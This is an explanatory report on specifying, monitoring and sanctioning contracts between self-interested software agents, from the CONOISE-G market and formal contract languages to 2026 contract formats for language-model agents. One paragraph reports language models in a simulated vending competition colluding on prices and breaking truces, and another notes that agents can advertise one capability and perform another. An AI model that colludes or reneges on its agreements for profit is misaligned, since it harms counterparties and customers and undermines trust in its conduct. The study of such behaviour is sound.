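# Policing contracts between self-interested software agents: specification, detection of breaches, and sanctions

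## Why agents break contracts and what policing adds

A software agent is a program that chooses its own actions to further its owner's interests. When agents with different owners trade, each relies on the others to keep their agreements, but a better offer can give an agent a reason to break its own. Contract policing means specifying what each agent owes, checking whether it delivered, and penalizing it if it did not.

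A contract here is an explicit agreement that states what each party must, may and must not do, and the consequences of a breach. Each clause is a norm, which can be an obligation, a prohibition or a permission. In *Supervised Interaction*, an early scheme for contracts between trading agents, Kollingbaum and Norman treat every such deal as in effect a contract between the human organisations that sent the agents, and hold those organisations, rather than the agents, ultimately responsible for carrying it out.

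### The CONOISE-G market

In the early 2000s the CONOISE-G project, run by BT Exact and the universities of Aberdeen, Cardiff and Southampton, built an experimental market in which this problem arises. *Monitoring, Policing and Trust for Grid-Based Virtual Organisations*, by Patel, Teacy and colleagues, describes the project's standard scenario. Lucy is visiting the 2012 Olympic Games, which were then still some years away, and wants several services on her handheld computer. Each month she wants 50 minutes of entertainment and 100 text messages, and each day she wants 10 news updates, 60 minutes of clips from the Games and 10 ticket alerts. Five service providers sell parts of this package, each in limited quantity. No single provider can supply the 50 minutes of entertainment, so at least two have to combine.

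They do so by forming a virtual organisation, a temporary group of independent agents that pool resources to supply a service together. One provider acts as manager. It asks a yellow pages agent (a directory) who sells what, and invites bids. A quality agent and a trust component rate the bids, and a clearing agent picks the best combination. The manager is then responsible for the whole package, and Lucy need not know which provider does what. Two more agents matter when something goes wrong. A monitoring agent passes on events from the system's sensors to any agent that has asked for them, and a policing agent takes complaints.

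Some providers in the scenario are bad at the job or dishonest. One promises clips at 24 frames per second or better and then drops below that rate; another advertises tickets it does not have. But a provider can also sign honestly, be able to deliver, and still break the contract later. *Policing Virtual Organizations* (Oren, Norman and colleagues, 2004) lists five things an agent can do with a new request: ignore it, serve it alone, serve it through an existing virtual organisation, form a new one, or break existing commitments to make room. Because capacity is finite, breaking commitments will sometimes benefit the agent most.

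Chalmers, Preece and colleagues, in *Commitment Management Through Constraint Reification*, worked out how an agent in this market could make the choice. In their example two agents pool a resource, one with 12 units and the other with 10. Three customers already have claims on it: c1 to 5 units from time 0 to time 5, c2 to 3 units from 6 to 10, and c3 to 5 units from 0 to 7. A newcomer asks for 15 units throughout, from 0 to 10. At the start only 12 of the 22 units are free, so the agents must either refuse the newcomer or drop somebody. A constraint solver marks each commitment as kept or broken and lists the schedules that fit. The agents then score each option *d* by the revenue from new and kept commitments, less the penalties for dropped ones:

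$$\text{value}(d) = \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{new} \,\cup\, \text{kept}} \text{rev}(c) \; - \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{dropped}} \text{pen}(c)$$

The three existing commitments bring in 5, 12 and 7, the new one would bring in 15, and dropping any commitment carries a penalty of 5.

| Option | Revenue | Penalties | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the newcomer | 5 + 12 + 7 = 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Accept, drop c1 and c2 | 15 + 7 = 22 | 10 | 12 |
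| Accept, drop c3 | 15 + 5 + 12 = 32 | 5 | 27 |

So the agents drop c3, even though that customer pays 0.2 per unit and the newcomer pays only 0.1. The newcomer's larger volume outweighs its lower price, and the penalty for dropping c3 is too small to change the result.

This sum includes the customer behind c3 only as 7 of revenue and 5 of penalty, and omits whatever that customer loses when the service stops. In a simpler example with invented figures, a provider has room for one more customer and has promised the place to A for 60. B then offers 80, so the provider would gain 20 by switching. A has already resold the service as part of its own package. If the provider switches, A has to refund its clients and buy a late replacement, and loses 50. The provider and A would together be 30 worse off, but the provider switches anyway because it considers only its own account.

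A could offer an extra 25 to keep the place, and both would prefer that to the breach. But A would then pay twice for the same thing, and any provider could threaten to leave just to collect the extra. This is close to what economists call the hold-up problem. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), an experiment with agents that negotiate their own agreements, describes how agents become reluctant to rely on future cooperation when the benefits depend on what others do. Oren and colleagues likewise expected that very few customers would use a market whose traders often fail to deliver.

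Recent language models also break agreements in simulation. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year and let them email each other under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that, across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT two and Kimi one. These are counts, not rates, and a model that joins more truces has more to break. The truces were also price-coordination schemes, possibly illegal, and customers gain when such schemes collapse. Still, the language models arrived at reneging while running a business for profit, whereas Chalmers and colleagues had to write that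 option into their agents.

### What a trust rating leaves undone

Agents can protect themselves by choosing partners carefully, and the CONOISE-G market gives them a way to measure trust. *Agent-Based Virtual Organisations for the Grid*, by Patel, Teacy and colleagues, describes how each agent counts its past successes and failures with a provider. The agent uses the two counts as the parameters α and β of a beta distribution (a probability distribution over the values from 0 to 1) and takes the mean, α/(α + β), as its trust in that provider. Eighteen successes and two failures give 0.90. If the provider now drops a customer, the figure falls to 18/21, or about 0.86. The lower figure warns future customers and may lose the provider some business, but it does not repay the 50 that the dropped customer lost.

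Patel and colleagues accept that ratings make a bad agent less likely to join a virtual organisation, but that they do nothing to reduce the damage once an agent has contracted for a service and failed to deliver it. A good record also offers little protection against reneging, because the rating averages over past situations, while the decision to renege depends on the offer that has just come in. A provider with a clean record may never have had a tempting offer.

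Rating an agent also requires establishing who was at fault. If Lucy's news stops, the cause may be the news provider, the manager that routed her request, or a network failure that neither could prevent. In the CONOISE-G design, the policing agent determines the cause and reports it to the trust component, so ratings depend on policing and cannot replace it.

### Preventing a breach or reacting to it

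A market does not need complaints and findings if it makes a breach technically impossible, which the literature calls regimentation. The alternative, enforcement, leaves the agent free to break the norm but attaches a consequence to doing so. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) calls the two approaches "regimented" and "regulated". In *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (2007), Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum give an everyday example of regimentation from online shopping, where the shop does not send the goods until the buyer has agreed to the card payment.

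They also compare two ways of playing chess. A chess program that accepts only legal moves regiments the rules. With a referee, a player can make an illegal move, perhaps to distract the opponent, and the referee reacts. The games differ even though the rules are the same, because we can learn something about a player from their compliance only if they could have broken the rules. Similarly, trust ratings are informative only about things the agent could have done otherwise.

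A market can use regimentation where the forbidden act has to pass through something the market controls. Grossi and colleagues cite AMELI, a platform that pairs every agent with a "governor" program that lets through only permitted actions. A governor in the CONOISE-G market could block a message that cancels a contract, but it could not make a provider carry Lucy's texts or keep her video at 24 frames per second, because the provider runs the network. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) describes regimenting all actions as often difficult or impossible.

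Making breaches impossible may be unwise even where it is feasible. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, points to exceptional cases in which an agent ought to break the norm, such as a driver who exceeds the speed limit in an emergency. Grossi and colleagues note that a postal service could rule out damaged deliveries by having every courier wait while the addressee opened the parcel, but this would make the service slow and tiresome for everyone.

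Punishing breaches after the fact requires less control over an agent's actions than preventing breaches does. But someone must be able to detect at least some breaches, and someone must be able to penalize the offender, for instance by taking a deposit, damaging a reputation it needs, or shutting it out. A finding of guilt has no effect on an agent that has no money at stake and no reason to come back.

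Most workable schemes mix the two. Kollingbaum and Norman's scheme relies on a trusted third party, and they illustrate it with a letter of credit. The customer deposits the price with a bank and receives a letter, and the bank notifies the supplier. After the supplier ships the goods, the customer hands over the letter, which the supplier exchanges at the bank for the money. A supplier that ships nothing cannot collect the money, so that part of the deal is close to regimented. Two steps still depend on the agents. The supplier may fail to ship, which leaves the customer's money safe but disrupts any plans that relied on the goods, and the customer may keep the letter after the goods arrive. The third party has to monitor those steps and, if necessary, apply the sanctions written into the contract.

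The 2026 experiment on self-negotiated contracts involves a similar choice. In one arrangement, a program enforces a structured record of the deal. In another, the deal stays in ordinary language, and at each turn a separate language model reads the whole negotiation and judges whether the deal covers a proposed move. Automatic execution then depends on that model reading the deal correctly.

### Breach and verdict

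A breach is behaviour that a contract forbids, or failure to do what it requires, whether or not anyone detects it. What counts as a breach depends on the contract's wording. If c3's contract lets the agents leave by paying 5, doing so is not a breach. If it obliges them to deliver and sets a fine of 5 for failure, dropping c3 is a breach, even though they pay the same amount. Some researchers use a broader definition. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiating language-model agents, counts a commitment as broken when an agent publicly states what it will do, specifically enough for a partner to rely on it, and then acts otherwise without a public retraction, even if the partner never accepted the commitment. The study excludes misunderstandings about what the commitment meant and plans that appear only in the agent's private reasoning.

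Evidence is anything that bears on whether a breach occurred, such as a log, a sensor reading or another agent's report. A verdict is the policing agent's finding, based on that evidence, of whether a party is guilty. A breach is a fact about behaviour, whereas a verdict is someone's conclusion about it, so a verdict can be wrong or never be reached. Grossi and colleagues give the example of a driver who speeds on a road where no police are checking, so no reaction follows the violation. Similarly, the CONOISE-G policing agent is designed to act on complaints rather than watch every transaction, which keeps the system workable at large scale. It therefore does not investigate a breach that no member notices or reports.

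The underlying difficulty is partial observability, which means that whoever judges a dispute does not see some of the actions or facts that matter to the contract. Oren and colleagues give the example of a client, A, which complains that its provider, B, failed to deliver a text message to C. A knows whether it sent the message, and B can find out what its network did with it, but C is unsure whether its phone had memory free at the time. The policing agent sees none of this directly and has to rely on logs and statements, some of them from parties that would gain by a false account. The contract also requires B to deliver only 75% of texts, so one lost message is a breach only if enough earlier ones also failed.

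In the example, the policing agent finds for B because A has not conclusively proved a violation, but B may still have broken the contract. A policing agent could also make the opposite mistake and find a breach where there was none. Which mistake it makes depends partly on how the system treats gaps in its records. Fornara and Colombetti (2008), in *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, check prohibitions by assuming that an action missing from the system's record did not happen. This is harmless when the record is complete, but when it has gaps, an agent that committed an unrecorded forbidden act is treated as compliant. If a policing agent applied the same rule to obligations, a provider that delivered a message but lost the receipt would appear to have defaulted.

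### The tasks of policing

Oren and colleagues divide policing into three tasks: say what should have happened, find out what did happen, and decide who is guilty from evidence that may conflict. They wanted a contract language with a precise logical meaning for the first task, and a structured dialogue for the second, in which the policing agent questions the parties and they argue back. For the third, they needed a way to weigh arguments by their kind and by the strength of the evidence behind them.

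In 2004 this was only a plan. The test market was still fully observable, so detecting a breach meant checking the state of the environment against the contract's clauses, which Oren and colleagues considered fairly simple. Trust and sanctions were not yet connected, and Oren and colleagues wrote that the agents broke commitments "with no second thoughts". In the later account by Patel and colleagues, the agent still compared the state of the world with the state of the contract, and the mechanism for arguing over evidence was still being built. Neither paper measures how often the proposed procedure would reach the right verdict.

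The fourth task is to impose a sanction, which is a loss that an agent suffers after a guilty verdict: a fine, a lower reputation or exclusion from the market. Fornara and Colombetti add that a sanction can compensate the injured party as well as deter the offender. In the case of the provider that gained 20 by dropping A, an order to pay A its 50 would compensate A in full and leave the provider with a net loss of 30. The payment shifts the pair's combined loss of 30 onto the provider but does not recover it. The sanction prevents a similar loss only if the next provider with a better offer expects the same order and keeps its customer.

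## Writing a contract that a machine can check

A policing agent can find a breach only if the contract specifies what each party owes in terms that the agent can compare with a record of events. "N will supply news promptly" may be good enough for two people who trust each other, but it is too vague for a program to check.

### The parts of a clause

Take the news service in Lucy's package, with M as manager of the virtual organisation and N as the news provider. *Specifying and Monitoring Obligations*, a chapter on writing obligations in a web ontology language, describes an obligation by the events that activate it, the events that deactivate it, the actions that would satisfy it, and a deadline. A contract between self-interested agents also has to name who owes the action, to whom, and what follows if it does not happen. Here is one complete clause, with invented figures:

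| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Who owes it | N |
| To whom | M |
| What activates it | M forwards a request *r* for a news update at time *t* |
| What N must do | Deliver update *r* to Lucy's handheld |
| Deadline | 5 minutes after *t* |
| What ends it early | M cancels *r* before N delivers |
| What follows a breach | N owes M a payment of 2 within 24 hours |

In symbols, $O_{b,c}(f, l, d)$ means that *b* owes it to *c* to bring about *f* no earlier than *l* and no later than *d*. With times in minutes, the clause becomes two rules:

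$$\text{request}(M,N,r,t) \rightarrow O_{N,M}(\text{deliver}(r),\; t,\; t+5) \;\text{ unless cancel}(M,r)$$

$$\text{breach of } O_{N,M}(\text{deliver}(r),\; t,\; t+5) \rightarrow O_{N,M}(\text{pay}(2),\; t+5,\; t+1445)$$

Each request creates a separate obligation under the clause, with its own deadline. Lucy wants ten updates a day, so N takes on ten obligations a day and could keep nine and break one. If M cancels a request after three minutes, that obligation ends, and N has neither kept nor broken it. Without the ending condition, N would have to deliver an update that nobody wants or pay 2.

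Naming the counterparty determines who may complain and who receives the 2. Lucy is not a party to this clause, so if her news is late, she claims from M under her own contract, and M claims from N.

A prohibition specifies a period instead of a deadline, and an agent breaks it as soon as it performs the forbidden act. An agent cannot break a permission by leaving it unused; a permission matters mainly because it lifts a prohibition. Some obligations require a condition to last, such as keeping Lucy's video at 24 frames per second or better. These obligations have no deadline, but they need a rule for how often to measure the condition.

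### The requirements of 2004

Oren and colleagues (2004) wanted their logic-based contract language to express deadlines, actions, service levels, norms and sanctions. They also wanted it to cover group action, group responsibility and the transfer of norms between agents, because virtual organisations are groups. They found no existing language that met all these requirements.

Lucy's 50 minutes of entertainment illustrate group responsibility. Suppose P promises 30 minutes and Q promises 20, but Q supplies nothing. If each owes only its own share, P has complied and Lucy has a claim against Q alone. If they owe the 50 minutes jointly, Lucy can claim from either, and P has to make up the shortfall and recover the cost from Q. A contract language that allows only one debtor per obligation cannot express the joint version.

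Similarly, the contract must specify whether N needs M's consent to transfer its news duty to another agent, and whether N still owes the update if that agent fails. If N owes nothing after the transfer, N can escape any obligation by passing it to an agent with no money.

In *Service Level Agreements for Semantic Web Agents*, Oren, Preece and Norman (2005) presented their own language, SWCL, with a new list of eight requirements. A contract language should identify the parties, refer to times, describe actions, impose norms, set rewards and penalties, and provide duties that arise when an agent breaks another duty. It should also refer to other agents and contracts, and make clauses conditional. The list does not include group responsibility or transfer, and they left a formal semantics for future work.

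The market avoids part of the group problem by using a chain of two-party contracts. Lucy claims the missing 20 minutes from M, and M claims them from Q. This is easy to check, but M bears the loss if Q cannot pay.

### Four families of contract language

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, adds an operator O to ordinary logic, where O(*p*) means that *p* is obligatory. Then *p* is forbidden if O(not *p*), and permitted if it is not forbidden. A program can use this logic to analyze a contract before anyone signs it and catch one that obliges an agent both to do something and not to do it.

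LCR, a contract language from 2002, combines deontic operators with actions and with branching time, in which each moment can have several possible futures. It also represents violations explicitly, so a contract can attach a duty to a violation, such as N's duty to pay 2 if it delivers late. The simplest deontic logics have trouble producing this duty because they treat whatever happens in every ideal outcome as obligatory, and in an ideal outcome N delivers on time and pays nothing.

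When every relevant fact is visible, checking an LCR contract amounts to proving a theorem. But Oren and colleagues found that LCR had no construct for rewards and penalties, had no way to refer to other contracts, and made it hard to specify repeated actions, which make up most of Lucy's package.

The notation $O_{b,c}(f, l, d)$ belongs to a second family, directed obligations with time windows. In the thesis *Electronic Institutions with Normative Environments for Agent-based E-contracting*, Lopes Cardoso (2010) developed this model for contracts between businesses, drawing on the United Nations convention on international sales. Under the convention, a seller who misses the delivery date may sometimes still deliver at its own expense, and the buyer may grant extra time or refuse goods that arrive early.

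The model therefore separates a missed deadline from a broken obligation. When *d* passes without *f*, the counterparty gains the right to react but does not have to use it. In the news clause above, N automatically owes 2 at minute 5, whereas in Lopes Cardoso's version M could accept the update at minute 6 and take no further action. This suits companies that want to keep trading, but it makes M's silence hard to interpret, since M may have accepted the delay or may not have noticed it. The model concentrates on obligations and leaves aside prohibitions and permissions.

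A third approach represents promises as commitments. The expression C(N, M, request(*r*), deliver(*r*)) means that N is committed to M to deliver *r* if M requests it. Researchers track such commitments with the event calculus, a logic for working out which facts hold after a series of events. Its rules list the events that start or end each fact, and a fact continues to hold until an event ends it. If M requests an update at minute 0 and N delivers it at minute 4, N's commitment is active at minute 3 and discharged at minute 6.

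This approach handles the transfer of duties well because it has standard operations for giving a commitment a new debtor or creditor. But the basic form has no deadline, so a debtor that never acts is never in breach, and designers have to add deadlines and penalties as further rules. The event calculus normally shares Fornara and Colombetti's assumption that an unrecorded action did not happen.

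Service-level agreements, a more commercial form of contract, list the services, the range in which each measured attribute must stay, and the payments due when it leaves that range. WS-Agreement, still a draft standard in 2005, gives these agreements a common format for parties, dates, rewards and penalties. It lets users choose their own language for the conditions, so two programs that can both read an agreement may still be unable to evaluate the same clause. It also provides no way to establish whether a violation occurred or who caused it.

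SWCL has its own language for conditions and a section that names the source of each measurement. In the sample contract, the market's monitoring agent supplies the frame rate and genre of a film, while the contract system supplies the time and a count of frame-rate drops. Oren, Preece and Norman note in *Argument Based Contract Enforcement* that most other contract languages lack such a section. The section lets the parties agree on a source before anything goes wrong, although the source may still be inaccurate.

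Here is how SWCL's designers rated four of the languages they compared. NoA is a more informal rule language by Kollingbaum and Norman.

| Requirement | LCR | NoA | WS-Agreement (draft) | SWCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the parties | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| Start of the agreement | no | partly | yes | yes |
| End of the agreement | yes | partly | yes | yes |
| Time limits in clauses | yes | yes | yes | yes |
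| Actions | yes | yes | partly | yes |
| Norms for each agent | yes | yes | partly | partly |
| Rewards and penalties | no | partly | yes | yes |
| Duties after a breach | yes | partly | partly | yes |
| Refer to other agents, contracts and clauses | no | no | no | yes |
| Conditional clauses | yes | yes | partly | yes |

The rating for SWCL's start times seems generous. An SWCL contract begins as soon as all parties agree to it, and the designers dropped an earlier start-time tag because few contracts used it.

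SWCL's sample clause also shows why a formal semantics matters. Every minute the system compares the frame rate with 24. If the clause takes effect, the provider pays the consumer 5 and the count of drops rises by one. But the printed condition is that the frame rate is *at least* 24, and the accompanying text says that a clause takes effect when its condition becomes true. Read literally, the clause makes the provider pay when the frame rate is high enough. A human reader can see that the payment is for falling short, but a program would follow the rule as written.

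### The 75% clause

A clause can also be free of logical errors and still fail to settle a dispute. The text-message contract in the 2004 paper gives no period for its 75% delivery rate. Suppose provider B has delivered 31 of client A's 40 messages so far this month, but only 6 of the last 10. B complies if the rate is measured over the month (77.5%) but is in breach if it is measured over the last ten messages (60%). More evidence would not help, because A and B can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether B is in breach.

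Counting deliveries over a calendar month makes A wait to find out whether B has complied. If A sends 100 messages a month, B must deliver 75. After 40 messages and nine failures, B must deliver 44 of the remaining 60, and A can't yet tell whether it will. A breach becomes certain only at the 26th failure. Once B has delivered 75 messages, it can drop the rest of the month's messages without breaching the clause.

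Counting over the last ten messages gives a quicker answer but penalizes bad luck. If each message independently has an 85% chance of arriving, B's service is well above the required 75%. It will still fall below that level in about 18% of ten-message windows, compared with about 0.3% of months with 100 messages. A lost message also counts in ten successive windows, so a penalty for each bad window could charge B several times for one failure.

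The word "delivered" needs a definition too. It could mean that B sent the message to the recipient's phone or that the phone confirmed receipt. A more checkable version of the clause might read:

> B delivers at least 75% of the messages that A hands to it in a calendar month, each within ten minutes. An acknowledgement from the recipient's phone proves delivery. Messages to a phone that is switched off or has no free memory do not count. The parties calculate the rate at the end of the month, and the clause does not apply if A sends fewer than 20 messages.

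This version settles the count, but its exception for phones without free memory means that somebody may have to prove whether a phone had free memory. The recipient in the 2004 dispute was unsure about this.

### Gaps and how contracts fill them

The longer clause still does not cover a message that arrives damaged, or a month in which B's whole network fails. Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not settle what each party owes in every possible situation. Contracts are incomplete because some situations are hard to foresee, others are too unlikely to justify writing a clause, and some terms depend on facts that nobody could verify later.

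Ordinary wording also leaves gaps. Oren and colleagues illustrate SWCL's requirements with a film contract that runs for 24 hours "beginning at midnight on the 31st of December 2005". The provider owes a film in every three-hour period and pays $20 for each period without one. Midnight on the 31st could mean the start or the end of that day, two readings that are 24 hours apart. The contract also does not cover a film that starts in one period and finishes in the next.

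Default rules fill some of the gaps that the parties leave in a contract. Lopes Cardoso arranges background norms in layers, and a contract inherits the norms of the layers above it unless its own terms override them. If M and N do not mention late payment, the market's general rule applies. Defaults keep contracts short, but a rule designed for typical sales may not suit an unusual deal, and an agent may not realise what it has accepted.

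Exceptions for events beyond a party's control fill other gaps. *Handling Mitigating Circumstances for Electronic Contracts* (Miles, Groth and Luck, 2008) gives the example of a manufacturer that must keep an airline's aircraft supplied with working engines. If an aircraft waits too long for an engine, the airline may deduct 30% from its monthly payment. But if the airline sent the engine's health data late, or insisted on a parts supplier that then delivered late, it sends only a formal reprimand.

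A program makes this decision by comparing the recorded causes of the failure with a template. If the record leaves out a cause, the program infers one. For example, if an engine is still unserviced less than ten hours after its health data arrived, the program treats the late data as the cause. This test is crude because it also excuses a manufacturer that had no spare engine and would have been late anyway. The rule for late parts cannot run as printed because one of the two times it compares appears nowhere else in its conditions. Miles and colleagues call the work preliminary and say it still needs practical tests.

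If the airline publishes its policy on excuses, the manufacturer can rely on it, but can also work out which breaches it can commit without penalty. If the airline keeps the policy private, the manufacturer has no assurance of leniency.

A third way to fill gaps is to add duties that apply after a breach, such as N's payment of 2. These duties can build up over several failures. In a small film contract in *Argument Based Contract Enforcement*, a frame rate below 25 brings one warning and the wrong film brings another, and the two together bring a penalty of 30. SWCL can also replace a clause after a failure, for instance with one that sets a stricter minimum frame rate. However, if a provider abandoned its text service, the 2005 version of SWCL could not yet adjust the contract so that the provider still owed the films.

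An agent may also fail to perform a follow-up duty. If N fails to deliver and then fails to pay the 2, a further duty to pay 3 may achieve nothing. The series must end in a measure that does not need N's cooperation, such as taking the money from a deposit or excluding N from the market.

People still have to resolve some gaps. Lamparter, Luckner and Mutschler (2008), in *Semi-automated management of web service contracts*, examined such contracts from a legal perspective. They concluded that full automation was not feasible under the law of the time and proposed a partly automatic process instead.

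### Contract formats for language-model agents

Agents built on language models take their instructions in ordinary language and may act differently each time they run. Several contract formats from 2026 try to set checkable limits on what these agents do. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with a reported case in which two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill.

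Their contract has seven parts: the inputs, the required output, the skills the agent may use, its resource limits, its time limits, the criteria for success and the conditions that end the contract. Each criterion has a weight, and the agent fulfils the contract when the total weight of the criteria it meets reaches a threshold. The rules conflict when an agent uses exactly its budget, for example by spending its last permitted token. The agent is still within its limits, but the contract counts as violated as soon as use equals the budget.

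A violation also ends the contract, whereas an SWCL contract can remain in force after one. Ye and Tan reason that most language-model agents exist for a single task and then disappear, so there would be no agent left to sanction. Instead, an outside program stops the agent.

They tested the format in four experiments. In the largest, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. With a contract, the agents had a limit of 50,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) and three rounds of revision. Without one, they had no token limit and up to six rounds. With the contract, average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the variance was 525 times lower. The success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9% (from 42 problems to 37). That difference was not statistically significant, but with only 70 problems the test could easily have missed a real loss. Average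 use was so far below the 50,000-token limit that the limit can rarely have mattered. The smaller number of rounds and the budget reminders in the agents' instructions probably account for most of the saving.

In another experiment, a program divided a token budget among three research agents for each of 50 topics. The shares never added up to more than the total, but one agent used 56,000 tokens when its share was 40,000 before the monitor stopped it. The token count is available only after a call to the model finishes, so a single long call can take an agent over its share.

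*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) handles a similar delay by keeping a reserve. In its example, an agent runs cloud jobs within a fixed budget, and the jobs take time to stop. The clause sets aside enough money to cover that time, and the agent cannot spend it. If the jobs cost 3 a minute and take up to four minutes to stop, the control program must begin stopping them while at least 12 remains. This method requires a known upper limit on the cost of stopping.

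Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, takes a different approach and allows for some lapses. A contract contains preconditions, rules about the agent's state, rules about its authority to use tools or spend money, and steps for recovery. Some rules are hard, and breaking one even once is a breach. Others are soft, and the agent has a limited time to recover. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, give the full definition. At each turn *t* the agent has a soft score:

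$$C_{\text{soft}}(t) = \frac{\text{number of soft rules satisfied at turn } t}{\text{total number of soft rules}}$$

An agent satisfies the contract if it meets each of two conditions with probability at least *p*. The first is that it breaks no hard rule during the session. The second is that whenever its soft score falls below 1 − δ, the score returns to at least that level within *k* turns.

With ten soft rules, δ = 0.1 and *k* = 3, an agent that breaks two rules scores 0.8 and has three turns to correct at least one. If it breaks only one, it scores 0.9, which is within the tolerance. It can therefore break that rule for the whole session, so any rule that matters on its own has to be a hard rule.

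The format also checks each turn on its own. A rule such as "deliver 75% of messages" would therefore need the current state to include a running count, and whoever writes the rule would still have to choose the period over which to measure the percentage.

Bhardwaj tested the format on 200 scenarios and seven models, over 1,980 sessions. Agents with contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. Part of this difference follows from the set-up, since an agent without a contract has no soft rules to check. The figure measures detection, so it does not show that the contracts made agents break fewer rules.

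The follow-up study tested 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When the two ran on the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions on which either failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap. This matters for group responsibility when a group promises a service and relies on one agent as backup for another. If each agent fails on 10% of missions and the failures are independent, both fail on 1%. With an overlap of 90%, both would fail on about 9.5%, so a group that based its service level on the 1% figure would promise far more than it could deliver.

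Some of the new formats also address excuses and gaps. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), a contract pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee about its tool calls. For example, if a policy service supplies valid authorisation, the agent must keep refunds within the authorised limit. The assumption builds in an excuse but can create a loophole. If the service supplies nothing, the guarantee may no longer apply, so the contract needs another clause that forbids refunds without authorisation.

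In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), an agent can comply by producing any of a class of acceptable outcomes, which can include declining to act or referring the case to someone else. This gives the agent an acceptable response when its instructions don't cover a situation. A contract between agents with rival owners would need to limit the option to decline, because a provider with a better offer could otherwise drop its existing work and still comply.

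The most thorough check of enforcement comes from *WebAgents* (2026), a design that separates the creation, hosting and running of web agents. Its developers introduced 716 violations into two workflows, such as a tampered software package or a charge below actual use, and ran 295 matching cases without a violation. The system blocked every violation and accepted every harmless case. But the tests used simulated outside services, and the violations came from 61 templates, so the result applies only to kinds of breach that the developers had thought of.

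Most of these formats set limits for an agent on behalf of whoever deploys it. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), for example, the agent's owner defines and signs the policies. A contract between companies must also give the counterparty a right to complain and a remedy for its loss. Agents from different companies can already find one another through the Agent2Agent protocol's "agent cards", which list an agent's skills and how to reach it. But as Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) points out, the cards are for discovery and routing, not enforcement. An agent can advertise one capability and carry out another, and nothing in the chain of delegation detects the difference.

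## Tracking compliance when actions are visible

An agent that breaches a contract is easiest to catch when somebody reliably reports every event that matters to the contract. A program called a monitor can then compare these reports with the contract and output the status of each norm. *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, by Modgil, Oren and colleagues, gives a detailed design for such a monitor, extending a framework they first published in 2009.

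The design divides the work among three kinds of component. Observers report facts, such as the arrival of a message or a deposit. The monitor uses these reports to work out which norms are in force and which ones the agents have broken. A manager then imposes sanctions based on the monitor's findings. (The "monitoring agent" in the CONOISE-G market only passed on events, so it would count as an observer here.) None of these components has access to the trading agents' internal workings, so the monitor can detect breaches only from the agents' behaviour.

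### A seven-day obligation, step by step

The monitor keeps a diagram called a transition network for each norm. The diagram has five states joined by arrows, each labelled with a condition. When the observers' reports satisfy an arrow's condition, the monitor moves the norm to the state the arrow points to.

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Abstract | The norm is only a template, and nobody owes anything yet |
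| Activated | The triggering event has happened |
| Not violated | The agent has complied so far |
| Violated | The agent has failed to comply |
| Expired | The norm no longer applies |

The main example is a purchase. Once the supplier tells the buyer that the goods are in stock, the buyer has seven days either to cancel the order or to accept it and pay. If the notice arrives on day *T*, the buyer complies as long as this condition holds:

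$$\text{cancelled} \;\lor\; (\text{accepted} \land \text{paid}) \;\lor\; \text{now} \le T+7$$

The last part keeps the buyer out of breach while it still has time to act.

Suppose the notice arrives on day 0. The monitor copies the template, fills in the parties, the goods and the date, and moves the copy to "activated". Seven days remain, so the copy moves to "not violated" at the next tick of the monitor's clock. The buyer's acceptance on day 2 changes nothing, but payment on day 5 moves the norm to "expired". Because the norm was in "not violated" when it expired, the monitor records it as fulfilled. A second order would have its own copy of the network.

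Suppose the buyer accepts but never pays. After day 7, two arrows lead out of "not violated". One goes to "violated", because no part of the condition holds any longer. The other goes to "expired", because the norm lasts only seven days. If the monitor took the arrow to "expired", it would record the buyer as having fulfilled its obligation, so it always tests the arrows to "violated" first.

The label on an arrow also serves as a short explanation. In the original example, the buyer consists of a purchasing agent that accepts orders and a finance department that pays for them. Two arrows lead to "violated", one for a missing acceptance and one for a missing payment. If the purchasing agent accepts but the finance department does not pay, only the payment arrow applies, and its label identifies the problem. If neither acts, both arrows apply and the monitor takes whichever it tests first,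 so it could report a missing payment for an order that nobody had accepted.

The five states also don't distinguish obligations that end without being performed. The plain-language contract releases the buyer if the supplier goes bankrupt. If that happened on day 3, the norm would expire from "not violated" and the monitor would record it as fulfilled, although the buyer had paid nothing. The buyer is not at fault, but a trust rating based on these records would credit it with a payment it never made. A separate state for such obligations would avoid this. The formal version of the example omits the bankruptcy exception.

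"Expired" is final, so a payment on day 9 has no effect on the network. If the supplier still wants its money after the deadline, the contract needs a follow-up obligation that the breach activates.

Norms that require a condition to last work differently, because an agent can return to compliance. Modgil and colleagues give the example of a duty to drive on the left, which moves to "violated" when the driver crosses to the right and back to "not violated" when the driver returns. The norm for Lucy's video would change in the same way each time the frame rate fell below 24 and recovered. The monitor notifies the manager at every move to "violated", so a frame rate that hovers around 24 could trigger many notices. The contract has to specify whether these count as one breach or many.

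### What counts as payment, and who reports it

A monitor can tell that a buyer has paid only from a message that the parties agreed beforehand would count as payment. Modgil and colleagues borrow this idea from the philosopher John Searle, who analysed social institutions through rules of the form "X counts as Y". Without an agreed rule, a party facing a sanction can object that the monitor misinterpreted the message.

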